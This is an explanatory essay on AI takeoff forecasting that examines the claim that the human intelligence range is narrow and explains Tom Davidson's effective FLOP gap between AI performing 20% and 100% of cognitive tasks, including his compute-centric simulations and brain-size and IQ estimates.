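# The effective-compute gap between partial and full automation, and the claim that the human range is narrow

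## The claim that the village idiot and Einstein are close together

The human range is the distance between weak and outstanding human performance, on one task or in thinking generally. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) care about its width because a machine that keeps improving has to pass through it. If the range is narrow, AI systems will outdo everyone soon after they can first do a useful share of human work. If it is wide, societies may live with machines of middling ability for years or decades. Forecasters call the period in which AI goes from large economic usefulness to full human-level ability or beyond "takeoff", and they disagree about which points mark its start and end, as well as how long it will last.

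The best-known case for a narrow human range comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI. In 2008 he placed a village idiot almost next to Einstein on a scale of possible minds. In 2023 Tom Davidson, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated a related distance. His best guess was that training AI able to do all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much computation, adjusted for better algorithms, as training AI able to do a fifth of them. It is hard to judge whether that estimate is based on evidence or on the older intuition without knowing exactly what Yudkowsky claimed and what others built on it.

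### Yudkowsky's two scales

Yudkowsky's essay *My Childhood Role Model* (May 2008, reprinted on Read the Sequences) explains a picture of intelligence that he used to draw in lectures. He starts with a line that has the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. He argues that people find this scale natural because they deal socially only with other people. His own scale puts a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end, with the two humans side by side, and continues a long way to the right. He also rejects a compromise that some academics seem to hold, in which mouse, chimp, idiot, average person, professor and Einstein stand at roughly even intervals.

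The essay's evidence is mostly anatomical. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. Einstein may have had some minor genetic differences, which Yudkowsky calls "engine tweaks", but the two men's brains are much closer in design to each other than the village idiot's is to a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky adds that a chimpanzee could not tell the two men apart.

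Shared brain parts are weak support for this claim. In the comments on Overcoming Bias, the blog where the essay first appeared, one reader pointed out that mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so by the same reasoning the distance from mouse to Einstein is tiny. The claim needs some other basis for placing the chimpanzee far from humans and the village idiot close to Einstein. The obvious candidate is genetic difference, or the time evolution took to produce it.

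Yudkowsky reports that at a conference in 2006 Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, objected that Einstein should be far to the right on the diagram. Yudkowsky put this down to a cultural gap. He had grown up on science fiction, and for him the right-hand side belonged to a "Jupiter Brain", a computer the size of a planet. He concedes that generalising from fiction is a fallacy. His later case for leaving space to the right of Einstein rests on physics. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that physical law permits minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than ours, never sleep, and can copy themselves. That may well be right, but the amount of room above Einstein does not determine how close the village idiot is to him.

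Yudkowsky concludes in the essay that Einstein is a parochial choice for the far end of the scale, and that someone who takes only past humans as role models will attempt too little. He makes no claim there about how fast AI will move from the village idiot's level to Einstein's. He did address speed in a book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, where he called sharp jumps in intelligence "the dominant probability", while admitting that he had no precise calculation to offer.

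### Bostrom's version

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the comparison to a much larger audience in *Superintelligence* (2014), and two reviewers reported different parts of it. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, reports Bostrom's claim that the difference between a village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the difference between Einstein and a superintelligence, Bostrom's term for a system that vastly exceeds human intelligence in virtually all areas. A forecast that AI will cross the human range quickly needs a comparison with something below that range, which the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) describes in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*. According to Davis, Bostrom notes that the difference between the two men is tiny compared with the difference between man and mouse, and infers that AI developers will need far more time to get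 from mouse to human than from an ordinary person to Einstein.

Bostrom also supplied something that Yudkowsky's essay lacks, a simple model of the speed of progress. Write *I* for a system's intelligence. Its rate of growth is

dI/dt = O / R

where *O* is "optimization power", the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and *R* is "recalcitrance", the difficulty of making it smarter by one more unit. Growth is fast where effort is high or difficulty is low. Bostrom expected effort to rise at what he called the crossover, the point at which the AI contributes more to its own improvement than its human developers do. He did not regard speed as certain; Brundage quotes him as saying that a slow takeoff "cannot be excluded".

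### From brain design to calendar time

Put together, the claim about brains and the forecast about AI make an argument in four lines:

1. Human brains differ little in design.
2. So human minds differ little in ability.
3. So little development effort separates a machine at the bottom of the human range from a machine at the top.
4. So AI will cross the human range quickly.

Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasting, gave a short version of the claim in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015) in order to argue against it. In her version, AI crosses the human range "in a blink", without spending years as an employable but limited worker. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander illustrated the claim with dates in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017). He wrote that if AI reaches the level of a mouse in 2020 and of a chimp in 2030, then for all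 anyone knows it could match an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein on 2 January.

The word "distance" changes its meaning twice on the way down this list. Bostrom's equation makes that easy to see. Put the village idiot at level *a* and Einstein at level *b*. Then:

- the distance in ability is b − a;
- the distance in development effort is ∫ R dI from a to b, the difficulty of each small improvement added up over the whole stretch;
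- the distance in calendar time is ∫ (R/O) dI from a to b, the same sum with each improvement's difficulty divided by the effort that people or machines are putting in at that point.

A short stretch of ability can therefore take a lot of effort to cross if *R* is high there, and a lot of effort can take very little time if *O* is enormous. Davis would object to the whole exercise because it treats intelligence as a single quantity. He thinks the expectation of quick progress beyond the human level depends heavily on that idealisation and weakens when one relaxes it. Even on Bostrom's terms, each line needs support that the line above it does not provide.

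Within hours or days of the 2008 post, a commenter, apparently Anna Salamon, questioned the step from design to ability. She distinguished how much design effort a mind takes to build from what that mind can accomplish. On the scale of design effort, she thought, the distance from chimp to human is obviously far larger than the distance between humans, since the genetic differences took so much longer to evolve. She found this much less obvious on the scale of accomplishment, particularly if one counts technological innovations. Yudkowsky, who evidently wrote the reply, granted that the scales are conceptually different and that his case is weaker on the second, but he doubted that the two graphs would diverge as far as his critics supposed. He also worried that a scale of accomplishment can be rigged, for instance by counting how often someone has invented general relativity, and that accomplishment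 depends on circumstances. If one of two identical Einsteins were locked in an asylum, he would look far stupider in the historical record.

Both worries are fair, but neither shows that the range is narrow. *The range of human intelligence*, from AI Impacts, the forecasting project for which Grace wrote, collects evidence against a narrow range. William Shockley found in 1957 that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones, who were also the most numerous. In one Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. These are differences among people already good enough to be in the field. AI Impacts acknowledges that learning and non-cognitive skills may explain part of them, and it is unclear how common such large multiples are.

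The inference from a small gap in ability to a small effort to close it has the least support. Davis calls it "true and important" that the difference between Einstein and the idiot is tiny next to that between man and mouse, but he denies that this settles how long the last stretch will take to build. He argues that scientists know less about what made Einstein exceptional than about the processes all people share, because the exceptional ones are much rarer. An engineer could fully understand ordinary cognition and still have no idea how to add the rest. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, raised a related possibility in remarks that Brundage quotes. He said that AI research might one day hit a wall of exponentially growing complexity, and that human intelligence may face it too. In Bostrom's terms, *R* would then climb steeply somewhere near the top of the human range.

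Evolutionary time, the measure Salamon used, is also a doubtful guide to effort. Brian Tomasik, who calls the village-idiot argument one of the strongest for a fast takeoff, points out in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* that most selection over the past 20 million years of mammalian evolution went into traits other than intelligence. The time evolution took to reach the chimpanzee is therefore weaker evidence than it seems of how hard that level of intelligence was to reach. Yudkowsky himself later treated the relation between effort and gains in intelligence as unsettled, and *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) presents the returns on "cognitive reinvestment" as a set of open questions.

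Converting effort into calendar time requires knowing how much effort developers will apply each year and how much extra effort speeds up progress. Brundage reports that Grace looked for a strong relation between funding for a technology and its later rate of progress, and found surprisingly little evidence of one. Bostrom's crossover suggests faster progress, since AI that does AI research could raise *O* severalfold within the human range itself. Tomasik expects much of that rise to come earlier and more gradually. He writes that one Einstein with a million village idiots working for him gets further than one Einstein alone, and that software dumber than any village idiot already helps human researchers in this way.

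### Counting effort in compute

"Development effort" is too vague to measure. For modern AI, training compute is a partial substitute, because most of a system's abilities come from training, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts the system's internal settings to improve its outputs. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, and each operation is one FLOP. The totals are so large that people compare them in orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so four are a factor of 10,000.

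Counting raw operations doesn't account for researchers finding better algorithms, which reach the same result with fewer operations. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying physical training compute by the efficiency of the algorithms, measured relative to the algorithms of a fixed year.

Suppose a company trains system A with 10^24 FLOP and later trains system B with 10^26 FLOP, using algorithms that get ten times as much out of each operation. B has had 100 times the physical compute of A and 1,000 times the effective compute. Suppose also that B solves twice as many problems an hour as A. On that measure, the systems differ in ability by a factor of two, although they differ in effort, measured by effective compute, by a factor of 1,000. They are three years apart if effective compute grows tenfold a year, and a little over six years apart if it grows threefold a year.

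The figures are invented, but the three answers are independent, so the factor of 1,000 can't be predicted from the factor of two. Effective compute is also an imperfect proxy for effort, because it counts what better algorithms save but not the labour of discovering them.

### Broken rocket cars

Grace accepts the first premise, that human brains are very similar, but denies that much follows from it about how hard it is to build better ones. She suggests that the smartest people's brains may be better copies of the same design as everyone else's.

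Grace's analogy is a yard of rocket cars that look almost identical, though some do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. Someone building his own car, still slower than any in the yard, would be wrong to infer from their similarity that his will be rocketing along as soon as it reaches two miles an hour. A slow car in the yard is a rocket car with a broken fuel tank. It already contains nearly all the design of a fast car, so an afternoon's work will fix it, whereas his car lacks that design and, Grace says, needs something like two centuries of work. In her extreme case, a dead person's brain can closely resemble a living one, but AI passing the level of dead humans long ago was not a sign that it was about to pass living ones.

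The biological version concerns harmful mutations, which arise in every generation and are removed by natural selection. If many of them impair thinking, the spread of ability in a population settles where the arrival of new mutations balances their removal. AI Impacts lists the mutation rate, the strength of selection for intelligence, and the harm an average mutation does as the factors that determine this balance. The list doesn't include the difficulty of inventing a better brain, so a species whose brains were easy to improve could show the same spread of ability as one whose brains were almost impossible to improve.

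A small fault in a good design can greatly reduce performance, so similar brains don't imply similar abilities. Nor do they imply that little development effort separates one level of ability from the other. The small change that separates two people may be a repair, which is easy only for someone who already has the working design. An AI that reasons as well as a weak human may lack that design, so a small change may not bring it to Einstein's level.

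As Grace states it, the objection is that if harmful mutations could by themselves produce wide variation, then observing wide variation is little evidence about anything else. This does not show that the human range is hard to cross. She allows an exception if the harm from a single mutation tracks the difficulty of designing a slightly smarter human. Better knowledge of where human differences come from could also change the conclusion. For example, AI Impacts says that if spending more energy on thinking made people substantially smarter, this would suggest that scaling up a mind brings large gains.

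Alexander thought the mutation account left too much unexplained. Whatever causes the differences between people, the gap between a mouse and an average person still seemed to him immeasurably greater than the gap between an average person and Einstein. His best attempt at an answer was to drop the assumption that the human range is narrow. On a hypothetical "zoological IQ" scale, mice would score 10, chimps 20, the village idiot 50, the average person 100 and Einstein 200. Humans would be so far above other animals that even badly damaged copies of the human design would score above chimps and could still differ widely from one another. A project that took five years to reach chimp level would, at the same linear pace, need nearly 40 years to get from the village idiot to Einstein. That would fit the record of board games such as chess, in which programs took decades to improve from weak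 play to championship level.

Alexander saw that this could also support the opposite conclusion. If evolution opened up such a vast range in so short a time, intelligence may be easy to scale once the basic design exists, just as a hydrogen bomb is hard to invent but easy to enlarge by adding more hydrogen. A very wide range of ability could therefore take little effort to cross.

### Wechsler's two- to threefold range

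Older measurements support a narrow range. In 1935 the psychologist David Wechsler, for whom the standard intelligence tests are named, published *The Range of Human Capacities*. He compared people near the extremes, about the best and the worst in a thousand, on traits with a natural unit of measurement, including physical ones such as running. The best often exceeded the worst by a factor of only two or three. Wechsler opened the book, as a contemporary review quotes it, by comparing the mathematical ability of "an Einstein" with that of average men and of an "idiot", a contrast that makes the human range appear "well nigh limitless".

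This is the most direct support available for the claim that human minds differ little in ability. It also answers part of Grace's objection, because harmful mutations could have produced hundredfold differences in these traits but seem not to have done so.

Whether a twofold difference suggests a narrow or a wide human range depends on what it is compared with. AI Impacts also cites a twofold difference, between the fastest sprinters and mediocre ones over 100 metres, and offers it as weak evidence that the human range is wide. Both readings are arithmetically sound. On a scale that starts at zero, the weakest person is halfway to the strongest, so the human range takes up as much of the scale as everything below it. On a logarithmic scale, the same ratio is about 0.3 orders of magnitude, which is small compared with the span from a mouse to a planet-sized computer. Yudkowsky drew his line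 without units, and one of his first commenters suspected that it was closer to a logarithmic scale and the academics' version closer to a linear one. Wechsler's figures can't be used to choose between the two readings, because they cover only people and the claim is about people relative to chimpanzees.

How far the ratios carry over to intelligence is also uncertain. Wechsler explained "capacity" in terms of volume, such as the amount of air a person can take into the lungs. One volume can be twice another because litres have a true zero. IQ scores rank a person against a population and have no true zero, so a score of 140 is not double a score of 70. The behaviour geneticist Eric Turkheimer, writing on the website Genetics and Human Agency, rejects Wechsler's conclusion about capacity as applied to intelligence. The cut-off at one in a thousand also matters, since Einstein was presumably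 rarer than that.

Narrow ranges in single capacities are compatible with Shockley's tenfold differences in output. If good research depends on six abilities whose effects multiply, and one scientist is 50% better than another at each, the first will produce about eleven times as much. So Wechsler's finding can be right about memory or speed and still be a poor guide to the range of human performance in the work that people would pay an AI to do.

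Wechsler's ratios can't be converted into an amount of compute without knowing how much training a given gain in ability requires, and measurements of human beings don't provide that. Systems A and B in the example above differ by a factor of two in the problems they solve per hour, which is well inside Wechsler's limits, but that doubling took three orders of magnitude of effective compute.

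## What the effective FLOP gap is and how it sets the length of takeoff

Davidson did not have to convert human ability into compute, because he measured the distance in compute from the start. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asks how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can readily perform all cognitive tasks (100%-AI) than AI that can readily perform only 20% of them (20%-AI). He calls the ratio the effective FLOP gap:

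gap = effective compute to train 100%-AI / effective compute to train 20%-AI

His best guess for the gap is a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, and he finds anything from about one order to about eight plausible. He circulated a draft in January 2023 and published the report in June. The size of the gap heavily affects the report's main forecast, which is the number of years between AI that could automate a fifth of the world's cognitive work and AI that could automate all of it.

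### A fifth of the world's cognitive work

Davidson uses "cognitive task" to mean any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely, or that the brain does. This covers nearly all office work and a good deal of manual work. For example, a plumber fixing a leak is doing cognitive tasks when working out what is wrong and deciding on each movement.

In the full report behind the summary, *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), Davidson weights each task by its share of all pay in 2020:

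weight of a task = pay people earned while doing it / pay people earned for all tasks

If people earned $50 trillion that year, including $500 billion for time spent on email, email would count for 1%. Davidson splits work into the smallest subtasks so that he doesn't have to give AI partial credit for half-finished ones.

With fixed weights, a task counts for as much after AI automates it as it did before. Under current weights it would count for little, because people earn little from a task once machines do it cheaply. An unnamed reviewer, in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, asked how much the choice of year matters and suggested repeating the analysis with values from 2000 or 2010. Fixed weights also leave out tasks that do not exist yet, which Davidson lists as a weakness because new tasks keep appearing and AI will help create them.

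"Readily perform" adds two conditions. Adapting work to the AI must be profitable, and organisations must be able to do it within a year if they make it a priority. A system that could do a firm's accounts only after the firm spent five years reorganising its records would fail the second condition. A system that meets both conditions counts even if nobody has deployed it. Davidson expects actual use to lag behind capability. In a post about the draft, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (January 2023), he guessed that AI would go from being able to perform 20% of tasks to 100% in about three years. He thought deployment would take about ten years to go from 20% to more than 95% of tasks, assuming that the AI is aligned (does what its developers intend).

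"Readily automate" is stricter still, because it requires enough computer chips to run a copy for every person the AI would replace. If people write a billion emails a day and the world's chips can run enough AI to write only half of them, AI can readily perform the task but can't readily automate it. Davidson defines the gap by what AI can readily perform and the length of takeoff by what it can readily automate. In his calculations, AI that can readily perform a task can almost always readily automate it too, because training a system takes vastly more compute than running it. By his best guesses, the world could run about ten trillion copies of 100%-AI by the time someone had trained the first one.

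Davidson calls the choice of 20% "fairly arbitrary". He thought a starting point of 5% was too low, because a few isolated successes such as self-driving cars could reach it, and 50% too high, because AI might already be transforming the world by then. At 20%, AI could add roughly $10 trillion a year to a world economy of $100 trillion, about half of which goes to labour. He thought the AI of early 2023 could readily automate less than 1% of tasks.

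### The two anchors and the curve between them

Davidson measures effective compute in 2020-FLOP, meaning FLOP used with the algorithms of 2020. His central estimate for 100%-AI is 10^36 2020-FLOP. It builds on Bio Anchors, a forecast by Ajeya Cotra that uses the human brain and evolution as guides to how much compute advanced AI needs. The model divides 10^36 by the gap to get 10^32 for 20%-AI, so an error in the gap changes the 20%-AI figure by the same factor. Both figures were far larger than any training run developers had done. Davidson cites a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, about 30 million times smaller than the one he expected 20%-AI to need.

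The model also needs to know what AI can do at every level of compute between the anchors, and it needs a few levels below 20% to get started. Its code fills them in from the same two numbers. With the best-guess values the curve runs as follows:

| Share of cognitive tasks | Effective compute needed (2020-FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 5% | about 4 × 10^30 |
| 10% | about 1.4 × 10^31 |
| 20% | 10^32 |
| 50% | about 5 × 10^33 |
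| 100% | 10^36 |

Between neighbouring rows, each additional percentage point of tasks multiplies the required compute by the same factor. The intermediate values are assumptions about the shape of the curve. The size of the gap depends strongly on where it starts. On the same curve, a gap starting at 10% of tasks would be nearly five orders of magnitude, and one starting at 50% would be a little over two.

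Davidson and his reviewer both borrow an image from the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which AI is a rising tide and human tasks are a landscape. In the reviewer's version, each task's area is its market value, and its height is its difficulty for AI relative to humans, in orders of magnitude of compute. Davidson's gap is how far the water must rise between covering a fifth of the land and covering all of it. Market value strongly affects the start point, since large low-lying areas flood early, but hardly affects the end point, which is set by the highest peak, however small its area. A task with a thousandth of the total market value could add several orders of magnitude to the gap if it were hard enough for AI. Davidson loosens this requirement by setting the end point at "~100%" of tasks, which leaves open how many small peaks may stay dry.

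### Dividing the distance by the speed

The effective compute in the largest training run is the product of the efficiency of the algorithms, which Davidson calls software, the FLOP that a dollar buys, and the dollars that the developer spends. When quantities multiply, their growth rates add up:

g(effective compute) = g(software) + g(FLOP per dollar) + g(dollars spent)

The length of takeoff is roughly the gap in orders of magnitude, divided by the orders of magnitude that developers gain each year.

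Davidson first works this out in a toy model that ignores any help from AI. He assumes that at some point investors "wake up" to what AI is worth and spend much more on it. He expects software efficiency to double about every 2.2 years from then on. He expects FLOP per dollar to double every three years or so at first, and global spending on compute to double about as often. One doubling is 0.3 orders of magnitude, so together these trends increase effective compute by a little over 0.3 orders of magnitude a year. Davidson uses 0.4, and he expects hardware progress to speed up over time.

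Developers can also devote a larger share of the world's chips to a single training run. While that share is rising, the total is about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. In Davidson's example the rise is worth one order of magnitude altogether, and then it stops. For gaps of two orders or more, this gives a simple approximation:

years of takeoff ≈ (gap in orders of magnitude − 1) / 0.4

A gap of four orders of magnitude gives a takeoff of 7.5 years, which Davidson rounds to eight. A gap of two gives 2.5 years, in line with his two to three. Halving the gap from four orders to two cuts takeoff by two thirds because the larger share of chips covers one order of magnitude whatever the size of the gap. The approximation fails for gaps close to one order, since redirecting the world's chips takes time.

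Trent Kannegieter, in *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023*, objected that the formula leaves out the quality of training data. He argued that data quality could get worse, for instance because AI-written text is filling the internet or because courts may restrict the use of copyrighted books. Davidson acknowledges the omission but is unsure whether it makes his predicted takeoff too fast or too slow. Takeoff would be slower than his model predicts if good data take long to gather, and faster if developers can produce them quickly.

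### Why automation shortens the crossing

Davidson's main calculation is a simulation called the Full Takeoff Model, which the research group Epoch programmed. At each step it computes the effective compute in the largest training run and the share of tasks AI can then do. It adds AI's research to people's research and calculates how much software and hardware improve as a result. Better software and hardware, along with a larger economy to pay for them, make the next training run bigger. Davidson uses semi-endogenous growth models from economics to turn research into progress. In these models, progress depends on research effort, and later improvements take more effort than earlier ones.

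In the simulation, crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude takes about 12 years with human investment alone, which is longer than in the toy model because the simulation includes more bottlenecks. It takes about five years when AI also contributes to research and the wider economy.

The main reason is that people can concentrate on whatever AI can't yet do. If AI takes over a share x of research tasks, human researchers have 1/(1 − x) times as much labour for each remaining task. AI can then do far more of its own tasks than people ever did, which helps to the extent that plenty of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. On Davidson's guess about how far it can, the speed-up in research lies between these limits:

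1/(1 − x) and [1/(1 − x)]^3

When AI does 20% of the tasks, the speed-up is between 1.25x and about 2x. At 50% it is between 2x and 8x, and at 75% between 4x and 64x.

In the simulations, automation shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5, and a back-of-the-envelope calculation gives the same number. Suppose that AI takes over tasks at an even pace across the gap and that progress gets only the lower of the two speed-ups. When AI does a fraction x of the tasks, a stretch that would take a year at human speed takes 1 − x years. As x goes from 0.2 to 1, the average of 1 − x is 0.4, so crossing the whole gap takes 40% as long as it would at human speed. Three quarters of that time is spent on the first half of the gap, because AI does most of the research in the second half.

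The full simulation is more complicated. Doubling the research effort less than doubles progress, because researchers duplicate one another's work. Some tasks need machines, and software research needs chips for experiments, which limits how much thinking alone can speed up progress. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited 100%-AI with no additional machinery would make hardware research about 100 times faster but raise world output only sixfold. However, AI research may be easier to automate than most work. Davidson estimates in his January post that when AI can do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, it will speed up AI research by a factor of 1.3 if it has also automated 20% of that research, and by 1.8 if it has automated 40%.

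### From five years to three

The model gives a takeoff of five years when every input is set to its best-guess value. To allow for uncertainty, Davidson also ran it 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges (a Monte Carlo simulation). The median takeoff across these runs was 2.9 years.

| Calculation | Time from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Toy model, gap of two orders of magnitude | 2 to 3 years |
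| Toy model, gap of four orders | about 8 years |
| Full Takeoff Model, gap of four orders, no AI automation | about 12 years |
| Full Takeoff Model, gap of four orders, with AI automation | about 5 years |
| Median of the Monte Carlo runs | about 3 years |

Takeoff is faster in the median run than in the best-guess run for two reasons. The median run's gap is somewhat smaller than four orders of magnitude, which shortens takeoff to about four years, and the chance that AI research is especially easy to automate shortens it by roughly another year. Among the runs that reach full automation by 2100, takeoff lasts less than 0.8 years in a tenth of them and more than 12.5 years in another tenth.

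Davidson's personal median is also three years, but he gives more weight to both extremes, with a 10% chance of a takeoff shorter than about four months and a 10% chance of one longer than 20 years. He allows for sudden jumps in ability, which the model rules out, and for practical delays, which it doesn't include. All 10,000 runs of the simulation take the gap as an input, so the three-year result follows from Davidson's guess about the gap and isn't evidence for that guess.

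### A larger gap can bring full automation sooner

In Davidson's model, a larger gap makes 100%-AI arrive earlier, provided that the compute needed for 100%-AI stays the same.

If 100%-AI requires 10^36 FLOP, a gap of two orders of magnitude means that 20%-AI requires 10^34, and researchers have to get there with little help from AI. With a gap of four orders of magnitude, 20%-AI requires only 10^32, so AI is already doing a fifth of the world's cognitive work, including research, when the largest training runs are still 10,000 times too small for 100%-AI. Takeoff lasts longer with the wider gap but starts much earlier. Davidson's January post reports that narrowing the gap enough to shorten takeoff by two years, with the 100%-AI requirement fixed, delays 100%-AI by three years, so 20%-AI arrives five years later.

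Davidson's reviewer found this relation counter-intuitive enough to recommend a warning wherever it might come up. It is confusing mostly because it depends on what stays fixed. If 20%-AI stays at 10^32 and the gap grows to six orders of magnitude, 100%-AI needs 10^38 and should arrive later. In the Monte Carlo runs, both requirements vary, and early arrival of 100%-AI tends to go with a short takeoff. The gap can't be larger than the distance from today's largest training run to 100%-AI, so if 100%-AI is easy to develop, the gap has to be small.

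Part of the effect also comes from the model's assumptions about the easiest tasks. Because the code derives the whole curve from the same two numbers, a wider gap also lowers the compute needed for the first few percent of tasks. Davidson has investors "wake up" once AI can readily automate 6% of tasks. Widening the gap from two orders of magnitude to four, with the requirement for 100%-AI fixed, cuts the training compute needed for 20%-AI by a factor of 100 and for wake-up by a factor of about 450. Investment then takes off earlier and speeds up everything that follows.

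This can produce odd results. Suppose someone decides that 100%-AI needs a thousand times more compute than Davidson thought, but keeps the same figure for 20%-AI. Entering this view into the model makes wake-up happen about two and a half years earlier, although the person has learned nothing new about easy tasks. It makes sense that earlier help from AI would bring full automation forward, but the ratio of three years to two is much less certain.

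### How much depends on the gap

Davidson also tested which inputs most affect the length of takeoff by moving each one from a conservative to an aggressive value while holding the others fixed. The compute needed for 100%-AI had the largest effect, followed by the gap, the penalty for having many people work on research at the same time, and the returns to software research.

In his January post, he calls the difficulty gap between the two systems "probably the biggest determinant" of takeoff speed, and the reviewer calls it "probably the most important input" to the model. These judgements conflict less with the test than they seem to. The test holds the gap fixed while varying the requirement for 100%-AI, so the requirement can only affect how fast developers cross the gap. If 100%-AI is easy, they begin takeoff with a small share of the world's chips and have plenty of room to increase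 it. Outside the test, an easy 100%-AI also limits how large the gap can be, so much of the requirement's influence comes through the gap.

The reviewer also criticised the method of changing one input at a time, which is misleading if an input's effect depends on the values of the others, and asked for results averaged over those values. The toy model has this problem, because the room to raise the share of chips strongly affects how long it takes to cross a gap of two orders of magnitude but makes little difference for a gap of six.

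The model's dates depend on the effective FLOP gap and also on how well research can be done in parallel, which Davidson ranks third among the inputs. Kannegieter, who gives five independent arguments for expecting full automation later than Davidson does, thinks the model is too optimistic about this. With the default exponent of 0.7, doubling the research effort speeds up progress by about 62%. Lowering the exponent to 0.1 reduces the gain to 7% and moves the best-guess date for full automation from 2040 to 2045. A commenter who made the same change with other settings got delays of two and three years.

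### The old comparison and the new parameter

The effective FLOP gap and the distance from the village idiot to Einstein both describe a last stretch on the way to human-level AI, but they otherwise differ considerably, so the gap is not simply a numerical measure of that distance.

| | Village idiot to Einstein | Effective FLOP gap |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | General intelligence, without units | Effective training compute, in orders of magnitude |
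| Start point | A person of very low ability | AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks by 2020 pay |
| End point | One of the ablest people in history | AI that can perform about all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional |
| Above the end point | A long stretch, up to a planet-sized computer | Not part of the gap |

Davidson's scale counts tasks, whereas the older scale from the village idiot to Einstein ranks whole minds. He allows that many narrow systems working together could supply the abilities of 100%-AI. His end point requires less depth than Einstein had, because it only has to match professionals, but it requires more breadth than any human has. No one has ever been a competent physicist, tax lawyer, translator and plumber at once, let alone competent at every job. The older scale leaves out this breadth, which may account for much of the effective FLOP gap.

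Bostrom's takeoff starts at human-level AI and ends at superintelligence, so it begins about where Davidson's ends. Davidson treats this later period separately and expects it to take less than a year. He argues that people already double the efficiency of AI software roughly once a year, and that 100%-AI would increase the research effort more than tenfold. Someone can accept this and still believe in a very wide gap, with decades of partial automation followed by sudden progress past the human level.

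Scott Alexander linked the old comparison to the new parameter in his 2023 summary of Davidson's report. He suggested that "maybe dumb people can do 20% of jobs", in which case AI as smart as a dumb person could reach Davidson's start point. Judging by brain size and neuron number, dumb and smart people differ in compute by less than one order of magnitude, which would make the gap very small. Alexander did not put much trust in this argument, noting that AI could already write coherent essays with good spelling, which some of those people can't do.

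Davidson's definition doesn't require this link. Imagine an economy with ten cognitive tasks that all pay the same. A system that is superb at translation and bookkeeping but useless at the other eight is a 20%-AI, though no human has that profile. In a historical parallel from Davidson's January post, machines may have taken over more than 80% of the cognitive tasks that people did in 1700, when most worked in agriculture, but the methods that achieved this came nowhere near automating the rest. A system that matches a weak worker at everything also doesn't have to be a 20%-AI, because the share of paid tasks that such a worker can do might be 10% or 40%. Alexander supports the 20% figure only with a "maybe".

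The link would hold if AI's abilities rose together, so that it mastered tasks in order of how hard people find them. Davidson points out in the same post that comparisons of chimps with humans, and of larger human brains with smaller ones, rely on a very similar assumption, because they place intelligence on a single scale and leave out the tasks at which AI has a large advantage. He still counts the comparisons as evidence about the size of the gap, and they lower his estimate.

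## Estimates of the gap from brain size and IQ

Of the evidence Davidson uses to estimate the gap, his comparison of brains is the most similar to Yudkowsky's 2008 diagram. Both put a chimpanzee, a very dull person and a brilliant one on a single scale, and Davidson then estimates how much computation separates them. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, he credits most of the reasoning about people to a document by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher.

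### From a tenfold larger brain to 110 IQ points

Davidson spent a few hours on papers that relate brain volume to IQ and concluded that a brain 10% larger might bring about 4.5 more IQ points. The rest of the derivation goes as follows:

1. The computation a brain does each second is proportional to its volume, so 10% more computation also brings 4.5 points.
2. An AI model gains as much from being 10% larger as a brain does. The size of a model here means the computation it does each second when running.
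3. A tenfold increase in size is about 24 steps of 10%, because ln 10 / ln 1.1 = 24.2. At 4.5 points a step, that makes about 110 points.
4. Training compute rises with the square of model size, so a model ten times larger takes 100 times as much compute to train.
5. A gain of 110 points, from IQ 45 to IQ 155, would take AI from performing less than 20% of cognitive tasks to performing about all of them.

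The gap is then a factor of 100, or two orders of magnitude. As a formula, with *k* for the power of model size at which training compute rises:

gap in orders of magnitude = k × (IQ points to cross) / (24.2 × IQ points per 10%)

Step 4 sets *k* at 2, based on the Chinchilla scaling rule, which is named after a language model that the AI laboratory DeepMind trained in 2022. Under this rule, a developer who doubles the size of a model should also double its training data. Each piece of data then takes twice as much computation to process, and there are twice as many pieces, so the total computation quadruples.

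Davidson points out two changes that would make the estimate smaller. A person with a larger brain doesn't live through more experience, so a brain ten times larger would use only ten times as much computation over a lifetime of learning. If AI training works the same way, *k* is 1. He also considers a narrower range of ability, from IQ 70 to IQ 125. Either change halves the number of orders of magnitude in the gap, and both together reduce it to half an order of magnitude, a factor of about three.

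| IQ range that crosses the gap | Compute rises with the square of size | Compute rises in proportion to size |
|---|---|---|
| 45 to 155 | 2 orders of magnitude | 1 order |
| 70 to 125 | 1 order | 0.5 orders |

Davidson chose the IQ range by intuition, and says so. On a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, only about one person in 8,000 scores above 155, and equally few score below 45. The narrower range runs from roughly the bottom 2% to the top 5%. Nobody has worked out what share of the world's paid tasks a person at any of these levels could do, and an error of 20 points at one end of the range changes the estimate of the gap by up to 0.4 orders of magnitude.

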